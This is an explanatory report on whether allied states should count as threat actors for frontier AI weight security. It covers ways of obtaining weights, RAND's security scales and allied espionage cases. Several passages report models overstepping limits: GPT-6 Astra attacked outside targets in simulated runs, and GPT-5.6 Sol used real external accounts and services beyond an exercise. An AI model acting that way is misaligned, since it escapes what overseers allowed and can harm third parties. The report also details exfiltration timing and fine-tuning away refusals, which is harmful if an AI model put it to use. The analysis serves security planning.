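# Whether allied governments should count as threat actors for frontier AI weight security

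## Model weights and the four ways an allied government could reach them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Training runs on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and by the end the weights hold most of what the developer paid for. They are stored as a file, and anyone with that file, enough of the right chips and fairly ordinary software can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the US companies behind most frontier models (the most capable of their day), therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models over the internet.

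Allied states test frontier models, host data centres that run them and can give legal orders to the companies that own those data centres. Yet people discussing who might steal model weights usually name China, Russia or criminal groups, and seldom mention Britain, Norway or the members of the European Union. Whether these allies should count as threat actors depends a good deal on what they could obtain and how.

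### What a copy is worth

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, separates closed models from open ones. Customers can use a closed model only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat product or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests to the model). Anyone can download an open model's weights and run, inspect or fine-tune them (train them a little further on new material). Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same with them.

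The difference is large because many of a closed model's safeguards are outside the weights file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these safeguards for a model that OpenAI rates as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. One program sorts conversations by topic, and a second model checks the suspicious ones and blocks dangerous replies. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. Staff and automated systems review accounts and can suspend them. All of this runs on OpenAI's side of the connection, so a thief who took the weights could run the model without it.

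Some protection is copied along with the weights, because OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse certain requests. But whoever holds a copy can fine-tune it, and protections built into the weights tend to hold up poorly against fine-tuning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked for open protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Protein models differ from Astra, so this finding is only suggestive.

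OpenAI's own tests suggest how much the terms of access matter. Under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (working code showing that an attacker could use a flaw). It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security professionals. OpenAI still monitors those professionals and can withdraw the setting at any time, but nobody can withdraw a copy of the weights.

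A copied model loses its advantage over time. When AISI compared open and closed models on cyber tasks in 2026, it found the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro about level with closed models released four to seven months before them. A government that waits may therefore get a comparable model without stealing one. Theft would provide that capability months earlier, which could be useful to an intelligence service, since in one supervised test Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, then needed 12 more to adapt it to the official release.

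Moving the file is quick. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A 10 gigabit-per-second link carries 10¹⁰ bits each second, so at full speed it would transfer the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The trillion is an assumption, because developers do not generally publish the sizes of their best closed models.

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

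Copying the model at two bytes per weight takes 27 minutes. If the defender limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, even the one-byte version takes more than nine days, which leaves time to notice. That is one reason OpenAI's list of security controls includes "egress restrictions" (limits on what may leave a network). These restrictions do much less against someone who can walk into the building, because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a phone. A state could also run the copy. Thirteen Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a terabyte, though a working service needs some more.

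### Whom to defend against

Security engineers start from a threat model, a list of what they are protecting, from whom, and against which kinds of attack. Threat actors are the people, groups, or states that the engineers treat as able and possibly willing to compromise the asset. RAND, an American research institute, has a widely cited scale for weight security that grades attackers from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states.

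People argue about which governments a threat model should name because the choice has practical consequences. If a developer rents space in a Norwegian data centre and its threat model names only Russia, it can count Norwegian police, Norwegian courts and the local staff's security clearances as defences. If it adds Norway, it can no longer count any of these, and must either find protections that don't depend on the Norwegian government's goodwill or keep the weights in its own country. Naming an ally can also cause embarrassment if the threat model leaks.

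The question reached the policy literature in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a scoping paper that Brookings, a Washington think tank, published on 3 August 2026. The paper responds to President Trump's announcement in May 2025 of agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to Iranian drone attacks that damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. Much of it concerns physical attack and dependence on Gulf states, but its discussion of jurisdiction also applies to closer allies. Brookings notes that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that "do not always align perfectly with U.S. interests".

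That sentence is mildly worded, and Brookings does not yet support it with cases. In the nine months after publication, it promises to map how these powers vary, from close allies to adversaries. It lists "foreign state intelligence services" among the threat actors for a data centre and does not exempt friendly ones. Read literally, that includes British services, but it is hard to tell whether Brookings meant to include them.

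The paper also explains why keeping everything in America cannot settle the matter. Developers can train a model more or less anywhere, but answering users' questions works better from machines close to them, because distance adds delay. Those machines need the weights, so a developer that wants fast service in Europe has a reason to put copies there, in buildings subject to foreign law.

### Which allies

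"Ally" is a loose term here. Britain belongs to NATO, whose 32 members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It left the EU in 2020. Norway is in NATO but not in Five Eyes or the EU. No EU member is in Five Eyes. Most EU members are in NATO, but Ireland and Austria are not. Ireland has no defence treaty with the United States, although American cloud companies run some of their biggest European data centres there.

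The NATO treaty concerns armed attack and does not cover trade secrets. Five Eyes governs what intelligence services share with one another. EU membership subjects a company to laws that the United States had no part in writing. A developer who knows that a country is an American ally therefore knows fairly little about what that country's government may lawfully demand, or what its intelligence service would do with an opportunity.

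### The four routes

A government could obtain a frontier model in four ways, which differ in who makes the decision, what the developer knows, and what the government ends up with.

| Route | Who decides | Does the developer know? | What the government gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated access | Developer and government together | Yes | Normally use of the model, perhaps with safeguards off; weights only if the developer agrees to that |
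| Compelled access | The government, under its own law | Yes, if the order goes to the developer; possibly not, if it goes to a cloud provider or data centre | Whatever the law allows and the order names: documents, use or weights |
| Government-held copy | The developer, usually by contract | Yes, about the handover; less about what follows | The weights, on hardware the government controls |
| Covert access | The intelligence service and its ministers | No, unless it detects the operation | The weights, or use through stolen credentials |

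### Negotiated access: the British tests

AISI is the best-documented case of negotiated access by an allied government. It tests models before and after release, and describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The published record for 2026 shows only in part whether it received the weights of any of the leading ones.

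In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI does not describe how it accessed the model. Tests like these need a model that takes instructions and sends back commands. Anthropic's servers could have provided that, but this is an inference from the kind of test.

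There is more evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The conditions under which AISI tested the model are more relevant here than these results. AISI could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. It complained that "the user API" often failed to supply summaries of that reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long runs. It had limited testing time and did not complete one group of tests. These details are consistent with AISI testing a model that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI does not state outright that it kept the weights, but AISI did not need a copy to get its results.

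The clearest evidence of safeguards being switched off comes from a test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that went wrong. OpenAI (2026) explained in a notice of 4 August that AISI was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with live internet access and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers disabled to measure what the model could do without them. AISI also says that it tests with "some safety filters disabled". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events in which a model went beyond the exercise and used real outside accounts and services; another laboratory's models accounted for the other 17. In the same notice, OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. So the institute requests these conditions and the developer can refuse, which is roughly what makes this route negotiated.

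So AISI has been able to use these models in ways that ordinary customers cannot, but no first-hand account shows it receiving their weights. It might still want them one day. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: black-box, in which a tester sees only outputs; grey-box, which gives a limited view of the internals; and white-box, which includes the weights. White-box work finds things that questioning a model cannot, and AISI has had a research programme on white-box methods since at least 2025. But white-box testers do not necessarily take possession of the weights, since they may examine them on the developer's own machines.

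The timeline of the Sol incident complicates the "yes" under negotiated access in the table. The evaluation began on 25 July. AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. OpenAI says AISI notified it on 3 August, nine days after the evaluation began. OpenAI knew that a British government body was using its model, but at least by its own published account, it learned what the model was doing from AISI.

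The UK government states that what AISI learns this way also feeds into its dealings with national security partners and international counterparts, and AISI agreed with its American counterpart in April 2024 to share model access as well as research. In its post on Mythos, the institute refers to its "colleagues" at the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A developer that gives AISI access is dealing with a state that also has an intelligence service, and knowledge of where a model's safeguards fail is useful to both AISI and that service. None of this suggests that AISI has improperly shared a login with anyone, and telling the government about dangerous capabilities is the reason it exists.

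There seems to be little security planning for this case. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of letting outsiders test a model, starting with model theft, and rate each risk for six types of access. They cover only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out government regulators and law enforcement, so a government institute that does similar testing gets no risk ratings.

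### Compelled access

Every state can order people within its jurisdiction to hand things over. An order for model weights need not go to the developer. A developer with no office in a country may still store its weights there, on a cloud provider's servers in a building owned by a third party, and the government could order any of the three to hand them over.

A British example is the equipment interference warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister can issue one to an intelligence service on grounds that include national security, and a judicial commissioner has to approve it beforehand except in urgent cases. The warrant permits the service to interfere with equipment to obtain communications or "any other information", which on a plain reading includes a file of weights. The service can require telecommunications operators to help, and the Act restricts what they may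 disclose about the warrant. The Act defines these operators broadly enough to include many cloud companies, so a cloud company might know about a warrant and be unable to warn its customer. The warrant also has to be necessary and proportionate, and it is unclear whether a commissioner would accept that copying a friendly American company's main asset met either test.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. To do so, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the request goes to the developer, the developer knows about it. Source code, the program that runs or trains a model,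 is separate from the weights, which the article does not mention. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers the weights, but the company would dispute this. The Commission is a regulator with no foreign intelligence service of its own, although the member states have theirs.

The EU and British powers raise different concerns, so it would be a mistake to describe both as a power to demand the weights. The realistic worry about the EU power is how much a regulator may see and how well it would keep that information secret. The British power might allow weights to be taken from a server without the developer's knowledge, under a law written long before frontier models were a concern.

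### Government-held copies and covert access

A government may want the model on its own machines, typically because it has secret material that it will not send to an American company's servers. Vendors already offer closed models for government networks cut off from the internet. The developer consents to this, as it does to testing, but here, as in a theft, the weights end up on hardware that somebody else controls. The developer cannot suspend an account on a network it has no connection to. It knows who has the copy and what the contract permits, but for anything else it relies largely on what the customer reports. Encryption can help protect the weights, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading them.

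Covert access does not require anyone's consent. An intelligence service might break into the developer's network, recruit an employee, or access servers in a data centre in its own country. It might also use a stolen login, which would let it use the model without taking the weights. Brookings notes that intelligence services have targeted foreign telecommunications and data infrastructure for decades, and it lists surveillance and manipulation of AI systems, as well as theft, as possible aims. Developers plan for intruders. OpenAI, for example, encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), monitors for attempts to copy weights out, and runs an insider-risk programme.

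The host state has advantages that a distant attacker lacks, because the staff live under its law and the cables run through its territory. It may not have to break that law to reach the weights. A British service, for example, can carry out an equipment interference warrant without asking the operator for help. The operation would be lawful in Britain but would look like theft to a developer in San Francisco.

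## Whether security standards treat allied states as attackers

Few people would dispute that Britain is able to take model weights from a server in London. It is harder to judge whether Britain would be willing to, and a developer listing threat actors can handle that question in two ways.

With a capability test, the developer lists every state that could mount an operation good enough to get the weights past its defences, and does not ask whether the state would want to. With a capability-and-intent test, it lists only the states that are also reasonably likely to try. A rough formula shows what separates the two:

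Expected loss = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × cost of a success

The capability test in effect sets the chance of an attempt at 100% for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile service has a 50% chance of trying in a given year and an allied one has a 2% chance, and that either would succeed one time in five. The yearly chance of a theft is then 10% for the hostile service and 0.4% for the ally. The two count equally under the capability test, but under the intent test the hostile service counts as 25 times the threat. A developer with a limited budget would then probably leave the ally out of its defense planning, though a 0.4% yearly chance may still be too high if a theft would be catastrophic.

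Applied strictly, the capability test puts the US government near the top of an American developer's list of threat actors. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites press reports that US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. Yet its analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign nation stealing in secret, which is sensible but not based on capability. Once a developer has exempted the US government, it needs a reason to exempt the British government or not, and that reason will have to be about intent or law.

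A developer that applies the intent test and waits for signs of bad intent may start building defences too late. A government's intentions are hard for outsiders to judge and can change after one election, while RAND expects some of the strongest defences to take years to put in place.

### RAND's scales

RAND based its scales on published sources and on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The operational capacity (OC) scale grades attacks and the security level (SL) scale grades defences. Each security level is meant to withstand attacks of the same number, so SL3 is meant to withstand OC3 attacks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reprints the definitions of both scales from the 2024 report.

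| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | RAND's examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
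| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

At OC4 and OC5, attackers have vast infrastructure and can draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. An SL4 system can likely stop most OC4 operations. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

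These definitions describe capability in terms of headcount, time, money, skill, infrastructure and access. RAND names no country in them, hostile or friendly. It describes part of OC4 as "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world", which does not exclude British or Norwegian agencies. A developer that takes the scale literally therefore already counts allied services as potential attackers.

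But RAND grades operations, and a state can run operations of very different sizes. The same service might mount an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much it wants the result. Norway could easily find $10 million, but whether it would assign 100 skilled people to stealing an American company's weights for a year depends on its priorities. Estimating what a state would commit to an operation therefore still requires some judgement of its intent.

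Intent also affects RAND's feasibility scores. RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely an operation of each grade was to succeed with each method of attack. Its instructions told them to consider whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given the cost and the risk. This applies once a state has decided to steal. RAND did not ask how likely any state is to decide that, which for an ally is a very different question. A Norwegian service that wanted the weights would presumably rule out an armed raid on a data centre but might consider a wiretap.

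### Legal powers among the attack routes

RAND lists 38 ways to obtain model weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to military takeover. None is simply a host government ordering a data centre to hand over a file, though the law comes up in several of them.

RAND notes that in supply chain attacks, governments may by law require suppliers to weaken their products, or may have secret agreements with them. In "organizational leverage attacks", an attacker uses financial or legal pressure to force a company to give access. The closest match to compelled access is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's leaders knowingly let the attacker in. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic with court permission. RAND counts this method as an attack route even though the FBI was acting with legal authority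 in its own country. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a British service with a warrant.

RAND also describes "break glass" access. Some companies let a few people, for instance in the legal department or in law enforcement, bypass the normal controls in emergencies or for legal compliance. This access sometimes includes all the encryption keys. RAND worries that anyone who compromises one of these people can get past most of the other defences. A developer that builds a channel for answering lawful British requests therefore also creates a target for Chinese hackers.

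The most important passage for a host state is RAND's warning that organisations will find their weights significantly harder to secure than its analysis implies if they are based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. RAND names no countries here either. A developer based in California that rents servers in such a country presumably faces much the same difficulty, at least for the copies on those servers.

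The 2026 report, which covers algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind a model), lists 44 attack routes, but "organizationally approved access" is no longer among them. One possible reason is that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover only acquisition "without authorization". They apply this to the transfer itself, so an employee with a valid login who passes secrets to an outsider counts as an attacker. A legal order is hard to classify under this definition because the host state's law authorises the transfer, the developer does not, and the definition does not specify whose authorisation counts.

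The report does use allied services to illustrate technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Australian agents who bugged East Timor's cabinet room, and German intelligence, which secretly owned a maker of cipher machines with the CIA. Neither operation targeted an American company, so the examples are better evidence of skill than of intent to steal weights.

The report is also relevant to allies that test models without ever receiving the weights. An outsider can infer some insights from how a system behaves and pick up others in a short conversation. Britain's AISI, which read the raw reasoning of GPT-6 Astra during its tests, is well placed to learn such insights, whether or not it tries to. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but a training technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point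 out that a thief without those could pass the technique on to someone who has them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say explicitly that their framework is conditional. It describes what an organisation would need to protect a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. The organisation chooses the adversary, and is supposed to consider whom it "expects to face". The word "expects" reintroduces the intent test. RAND's definitions include allied services by capability, but a developer can still exclude them by saying that it does not expect them to attack.

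### Company frameworks

Developers make their own commitments in safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model must have once it reaches a given level of capability or risk. RAND's 2024 report cites two early examples, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and most such risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

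RAND observed in 2024 that such frameworks often define their levels by the threat actors a model should be safe from, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. It designed SL1 to SL5 partly to fill that gap. RAND's definitions name no country, so a company that promises SL4 is promising to withstand most standard operations by leading intelligence services, including British ones, even if it did not have Britain in mind.

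Whether a company's own security framework covers allied states depends on small differences in wording. "State actors" includes an ally such as Norway, while "adversaries" probably does not, or at least lets the company argue that it does not. A commitment that covers only criminals and insiders leaves out every government, including China's. The security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can be read the same way, with the complication that the EU's most capable ally is the United States.

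Even a clear promise to stop "all state actors" may leave compelled access largely unaddressed. RAND's levels describe how well a system resists people trying to get past its defences, so a company could fully meet SL4 and still hand over the weights if a court ordered it to.

### What changes when an ally is on the list

A sceptic could argue that naming allies is a waste of effort because a defence has to hold against the strongest operation on the list, and adding a weaker attacker does not raise that requirement. For example, a developer that can already stop an OC5 operation by China needs no extra defences against Norwegian hackers.

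This argument is mostly right for covert theft from a distance, since encryption, monitoring and limits on outgoing data work the same way whoever the intruder is. But it depends on the developer being able to stop an OC5 operation, and RAND's experts disagreed most about whether that is possible. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that stops at SL3 has no assurance against OC4 operations by anyone. It may assume that only China and Russia would mount one, in which case leaving allies off the list matters because it makes the remaining risk look smaller.

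The sceptic's argument is still weaker when the ally hosts the weights. RAND's categories are cumulative, so an OC5 attacker is supposed to be able to do everything an OC4 attacker can. But a Russian intelligence service with a billion dollars cannot issue a Norwegian warrant. The "legal cover" that RAND counts among a state's resources is most useful within that state's own territory, and a single scale of capability cannot represent that advantage.

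Many of RAND's measures do not help when a government compels access. SL2 calls for guarded data centres that admit only authorised people, and SL3 calls for frequent sweeps for intruders. These measures work against burglars but not against police whom the building's owner has let in, because the owner's permission makes them authorised.

The useful measures against an allied state are those that leave the data centre's operator with nothing worth handing over. RAND puts confidential computing at SL4, and at SL5 it adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any backup method of recovering the encryption keys. If the keys never reach the operator, an order to the operator produces only encrypted data. The state would then have to serve an order on the developer, who would know about it and could challenge it in court. Naming allies as threat actors helps here, because a developer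 worried only about foreign hackers might have spent the money on guards instead. This protection depends on the hardware working as intended, and in mid-2024 RAND considered confidential computing promising but not ready for production.

Treating the host state as an attacker also makes SL5 harder to reach. RAND thought a developer would probably need help from "the national security community" to get there, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of insight protection to need government support in some cases. In California that help would come from American agencies, but in Norway it would presumably come from the Norwegian state, and a developer cannot easily ask Norway for help while designing the site to keep it out.

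A government that already holds a copy of the weights does not need to break in to copy or alter them. RAND covers this setting as "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. It is one of the five environments RAND considered when setting its security levels. A developer that sees the customer only as a partner will ask whether the building is secure against Russia. If it also sees the customer as a possible threat actor, it has to ask whether the customer could copy the weights to a second network or fine-tune away the model's refusals, and whether anyone outside would find out.

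### Whose loss counts

The theft of model weights can harm people other than their owner. RAND notes that companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models, and that public security becomes another reason as the risks grow. The developer, the United States and the rest of the world can each lose something different, and they may disagree about whether an ally counts as a threat actor.

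Suppose a British service secretly copies an American model, keeps it on a well-guarded network and uses it to look for flaws in Russian software. The developer has lost control of its main asset and missed out on any licence fee Britain might have paid. The financial damage may be modest if the copy stays where it is, and much greater if the service passes it to a British competitor. In either case, the developer did not consent, so it has good reason to count Britain as a threat actor.

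Washington's position is less clear. A close ally that uses the model to find flaws in Russian software may be helping the United States. But the US government has lost its say over who holds the model, and Britain could also use it where the two countries disagree, such as in preparing for a trade negotiation. An American official might reasonably object to how Britain got the model while being fairly relaxed about Britain having it. The same official would probably view an ally that does business with China differently.

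For the rest of the world, the main danger is that the model reaches someone who would use it for a large attack. What matters then is how many copies exist and how well their holders guard them. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, one copy carries a 2% risk, and five copies carry this risk between them:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or nearly 10%

The 2% is invented, and real thefts would not be independent, because two governments may buy the same flawed equipment. But the calculation does not depend on how the holders got their copies. If the developer sells the model to four allied governments and keeps one copy itself, the risk to the world is the same as if all four had stolen it. The developer, however, has made money from the sales and has no reason to list its customers as threats. RAND makes a related point, warning that one security team's idiosyncratic view could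 have consequences far beyond the company.

Theft by an ally can also hurt the developer a good deal and the public very little, as may happen if the stolen model is cheap to run but not dangerous. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the spread of insights that improve AI systems in general usually hurts the company that found them, while its effect on society is "highly contested".

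A developer writing a threat model for itself can therefore justify leaving out an ally that pays for its copy of the weights and respects the contract. But a regulator writing one for the public would have to include that ally, at least as a place where someone else might steal the weights.

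## What espionage between allies shows about intent

A developer cannot see the plans of the British or French intelligence services, so it has to judge their intent largely from what such services have done before. The argument for counting them as threat actors runs as follows:

1. Some allied intelligence services are able to take model weights.
2. Allied services have spied on friendly governments and companies before.
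3. Frontier weights would be worth the effort.
4. So some allied service may try to take them.

The first premise is easy to accept, at least for a service whose own country hosts the weights. The third has some official support. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier models would transform offensive hacking within months, according to The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. Governments that believe this presumably want such models for themselves. But open models catch up within months, while an operation at level OC4 on RAND's scale can take a year. A service would therefore gain more from lasting access that let it copy each new model than from a single theft.

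The conclusion is modest, since "may" could mean a chance of 1% or of 30%. It also covers allies as a group, which makes it easier to satisfy. If ten allied services each had a 2% chance of trying in a given year, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

A developer with servers in one allied country is mostly concerned with that country's intelligence service, and each additional country that holds a copy of the weights adds another service to consider.

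Most of the dispute is about the second premise, and the evidence for it varies a good deal in quality.

| Case | Target | How well established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain and Belgacom | A Belgian telecoms company | Leaked documents and a Belgian prosecutor's findings; Britain has never admitted it |
| United States and Angela Merkel | The German chancellor's phone | Leaked documents and press reports; no outright American denial |
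| Denmark's help to the United States | European leaders, Danish ministries, a Danish arms maker | Reported by journalists citing nine sources |
| Germany's foreign intelligence service | Governments, embassies and companies linked to the EU or NATO | Officially confirmed by a parliamentary panel |
| France | American companies | Stated by US government auditors |
| Israel and Jonathan Pollard | US military intelligence | Proven by a guilty plea; Israel later admitted it |
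| United States and Greenland | Politics and opinion in Greenland and Denmark | Reported from two unnamed sources |

### Belgacom

The British intrusion into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, is the closest match to a theft of weights, because one ally's intelligence service broke into another ally's company. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) describes how GCHQ lured Belgacom engineers to a fake LinkedIn page, infected their computers and stole their keys to the secure parts of the network. GCHQ got into the network during 2011 and began monitoring its traffic. The malware looked like Microsoft software and sent data out during business hours, when ordinary traffic helped hide the transfers.

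Belgacom noticed a faulty email server in the summer of 2012 but took it for a routine problem. Its staff recognised the intrusion only in June 2013, almost two and a half years after it began. Investigators then traced the stolen data to servers rented under fake identities. That September, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), identified the intruders as British.

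A confidential report by Belgium's federal prosecutor reached the same conclusion. Hope writes in *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* that investigators traced the spyware to three internet addresses in Britain that apparently belonged to front companies. Britain refused to help identify the people behind them, saying that helping would endanger its sovereignty, security and public order.

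Belgacom bore most of the consequences, replacing thousands of computers and committing more than $55 million to improving its security. The prosecutor's report found too little evidence to charge anyone, according to the South China Morning Post's *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’*. The Intercept's sources did not expect Britain to face sanctions, pay compensation or apologize.

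Someone stealing weights could use much the same method by finding the employees with access, taking their keys and moving the data out slowly. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in three months at only about 1 megabit per second, and Belgacom took much longer than three months to notice its intruders.

GCHQ targeted Belgacom to get other people's communications. Belgacom carried calls and data between Europe and the Middle East, Africa and South America, and its customers included NATO and the main EU institutions. The Intercept also lists Gemalto, a Dutch security company, and Comfone, a Swiss company that handles mobile billing records, among GCHQ's targets. The messages customers type into an AI developer's model are also worth reading to an intelligence service. The Belgacom case may therefore be better evidence that an allied service would try to read those messages than that it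 would copy the weights.

### Leaders' phones and other countries' secrets

The Snowden documents also suggested that the NSA had tapped Merkel's phone. The White House said that it was not listening to her phone and would not do so in future, according to The New Times' *Denmark helped US gather data on European officials, says report*. The statement did not address whether it had listened in the past, so it was neither an outright denial nor a confession.

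In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR and several partners reported that Denmark's military intelligence service, FE, had helped the NSA spy on Merkel and other politicians in Germany, France, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands. East Coast Radio's *US spied on Merkel, European allies with Danish help* adds that the NSA could access text messages, calls and internet traffic, and that it was unclear whether Denmark had authorised this use of its surveillance system. The targets also included Denmark's own foreign and finance ministries and a Danish weapons manufacturer, according to DW's *Danish secret service helped US spy on Merkel* (2021).

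This case matters for a developer choosing where to put its servers, who would have to consider whom the host country's intelligence service works with as well as what the host wants. Norway, for example, might not want to take an American company's weights, but its intelligence service could still help a partner that did. In the Danish case the partner was American, which may reassure an American developer somewhat.

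DW reports that the Danish government forced out FE's leadership in 2020 after learning how far the cooperation went. Relations between the governments seem to have suffered less. Merkel and French President Emmanuel Macron asked for an explanation, and Merkel said she was "reassured" by Denmark's response, according to DW's *Germany, France demand answers on US-Danish spying scandal* (2021).

When Merkel said in 2013 that spying among friends was unacceptable, Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was doing it. The best evidence is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016), in which a parliamentary oversight panel examined about 3,300 past BND targets with links to EU or NATO states. The BND filtered communications for some 15,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers belonging to these targets. More than two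 thirds of the targets were diplomatic missions, and several dozen were companies and other organisations in fields such as aerospace, arms, transport and consulting.

The panel thought that about a third of the targeting was very probably lawful. It found many of the remaining cases doubtful or worse, including the targeting of ministers and of one EU institution. In the one company case it describes in detail, the BND was interested in business deals involving other countries, and the panel questioned whether this justified targeting the company. The panel found that, almost everywhere, the BND watched its allies mainly to learn about third countries.

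The Deutscher Bundestag panel found that the BND's technical department had wide freedom in choosing targets and no written service rules, and that nobody regularly weighed the likely intelligence against the political risk. The BND's president reportedly learned of this targeting only in October 2013, when he proposed largely ending it and the Chancellery agreed. Merkel could therefore have been sincere and still have given a developer a poor guide to what German intelligence would do.

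In January 2026 the newspaper *Die Zeit* reported that the BND had also listened to some of President Obama's calls from Air Force One, although the United States was not on its official list of intelligence priorities. According to heise online's *Eavesdropping among friends is okay*, the transcripts went into a single folder that only a few senior officials saw. The evidence for this claim is weaker, since the account comes from insiders and the BND has not commented.

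A more recent case, also unconfirmed, involves Greenland. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior US intelligence officials had told the agencies to learn more about Greenland's independence movement and local attitudes to American mining. The article, which To Vima carried as *U.S. Orders Intelligence Agencies to Step Up Spying on Greenland*, relies on two people familiar with the order. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, attacked the leak of classified information but did not deny the order. *Leaked Report of US Intel Agencies Eyeing Greenland Irks Denmark* (Allen, 2025) reports that Denmark's foreign minister said he would call the US ambassador.

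A former US intelligence official told the Journal that agencies have limited resources and usually point them at perceived threats, "not allied countries". This supports treating an allied government as less likely than Russia to try to steal model weights. It also suggests that the likelihood can rise when an ally has something that government badly wants.

### Allies that took American technology

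The phone taps show governments trying to learn what other people know or plan. Model weights are a product that cost a great deal to develop, and an intelligence service that listens to a chancellor's calls won't necessarily steal from a company. This is a serious weakness in the argument from past espionage, though the older American record on technology theft partly addresses it.

GAO's *Economic Espionage*, testimony from the US Congress's auditors, states that espionage by Soviet, French and Israeli intelligence agencies saved those countries billions of dollars and many years of research. These are American findings about foreign services, and they are much less detailed than the leaked British documents or the German panel's report.

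*Economic Espionage* (Cooper, 1996), a later GAO statement based on information from the FBI and intelligence agencies, covers five US allies, which it calls Countries A to E. In the late 1980s, Country B's intelligence service recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms. The agents were apparently stealing unusually sensitive technical information for a struggling company in Country B. In a note on its copy of GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), the Federation of American Scientists repeats a rumour that Country B is France and Country A is Israel. GAO did not confirm this, so the computer case is not a proven French operation.

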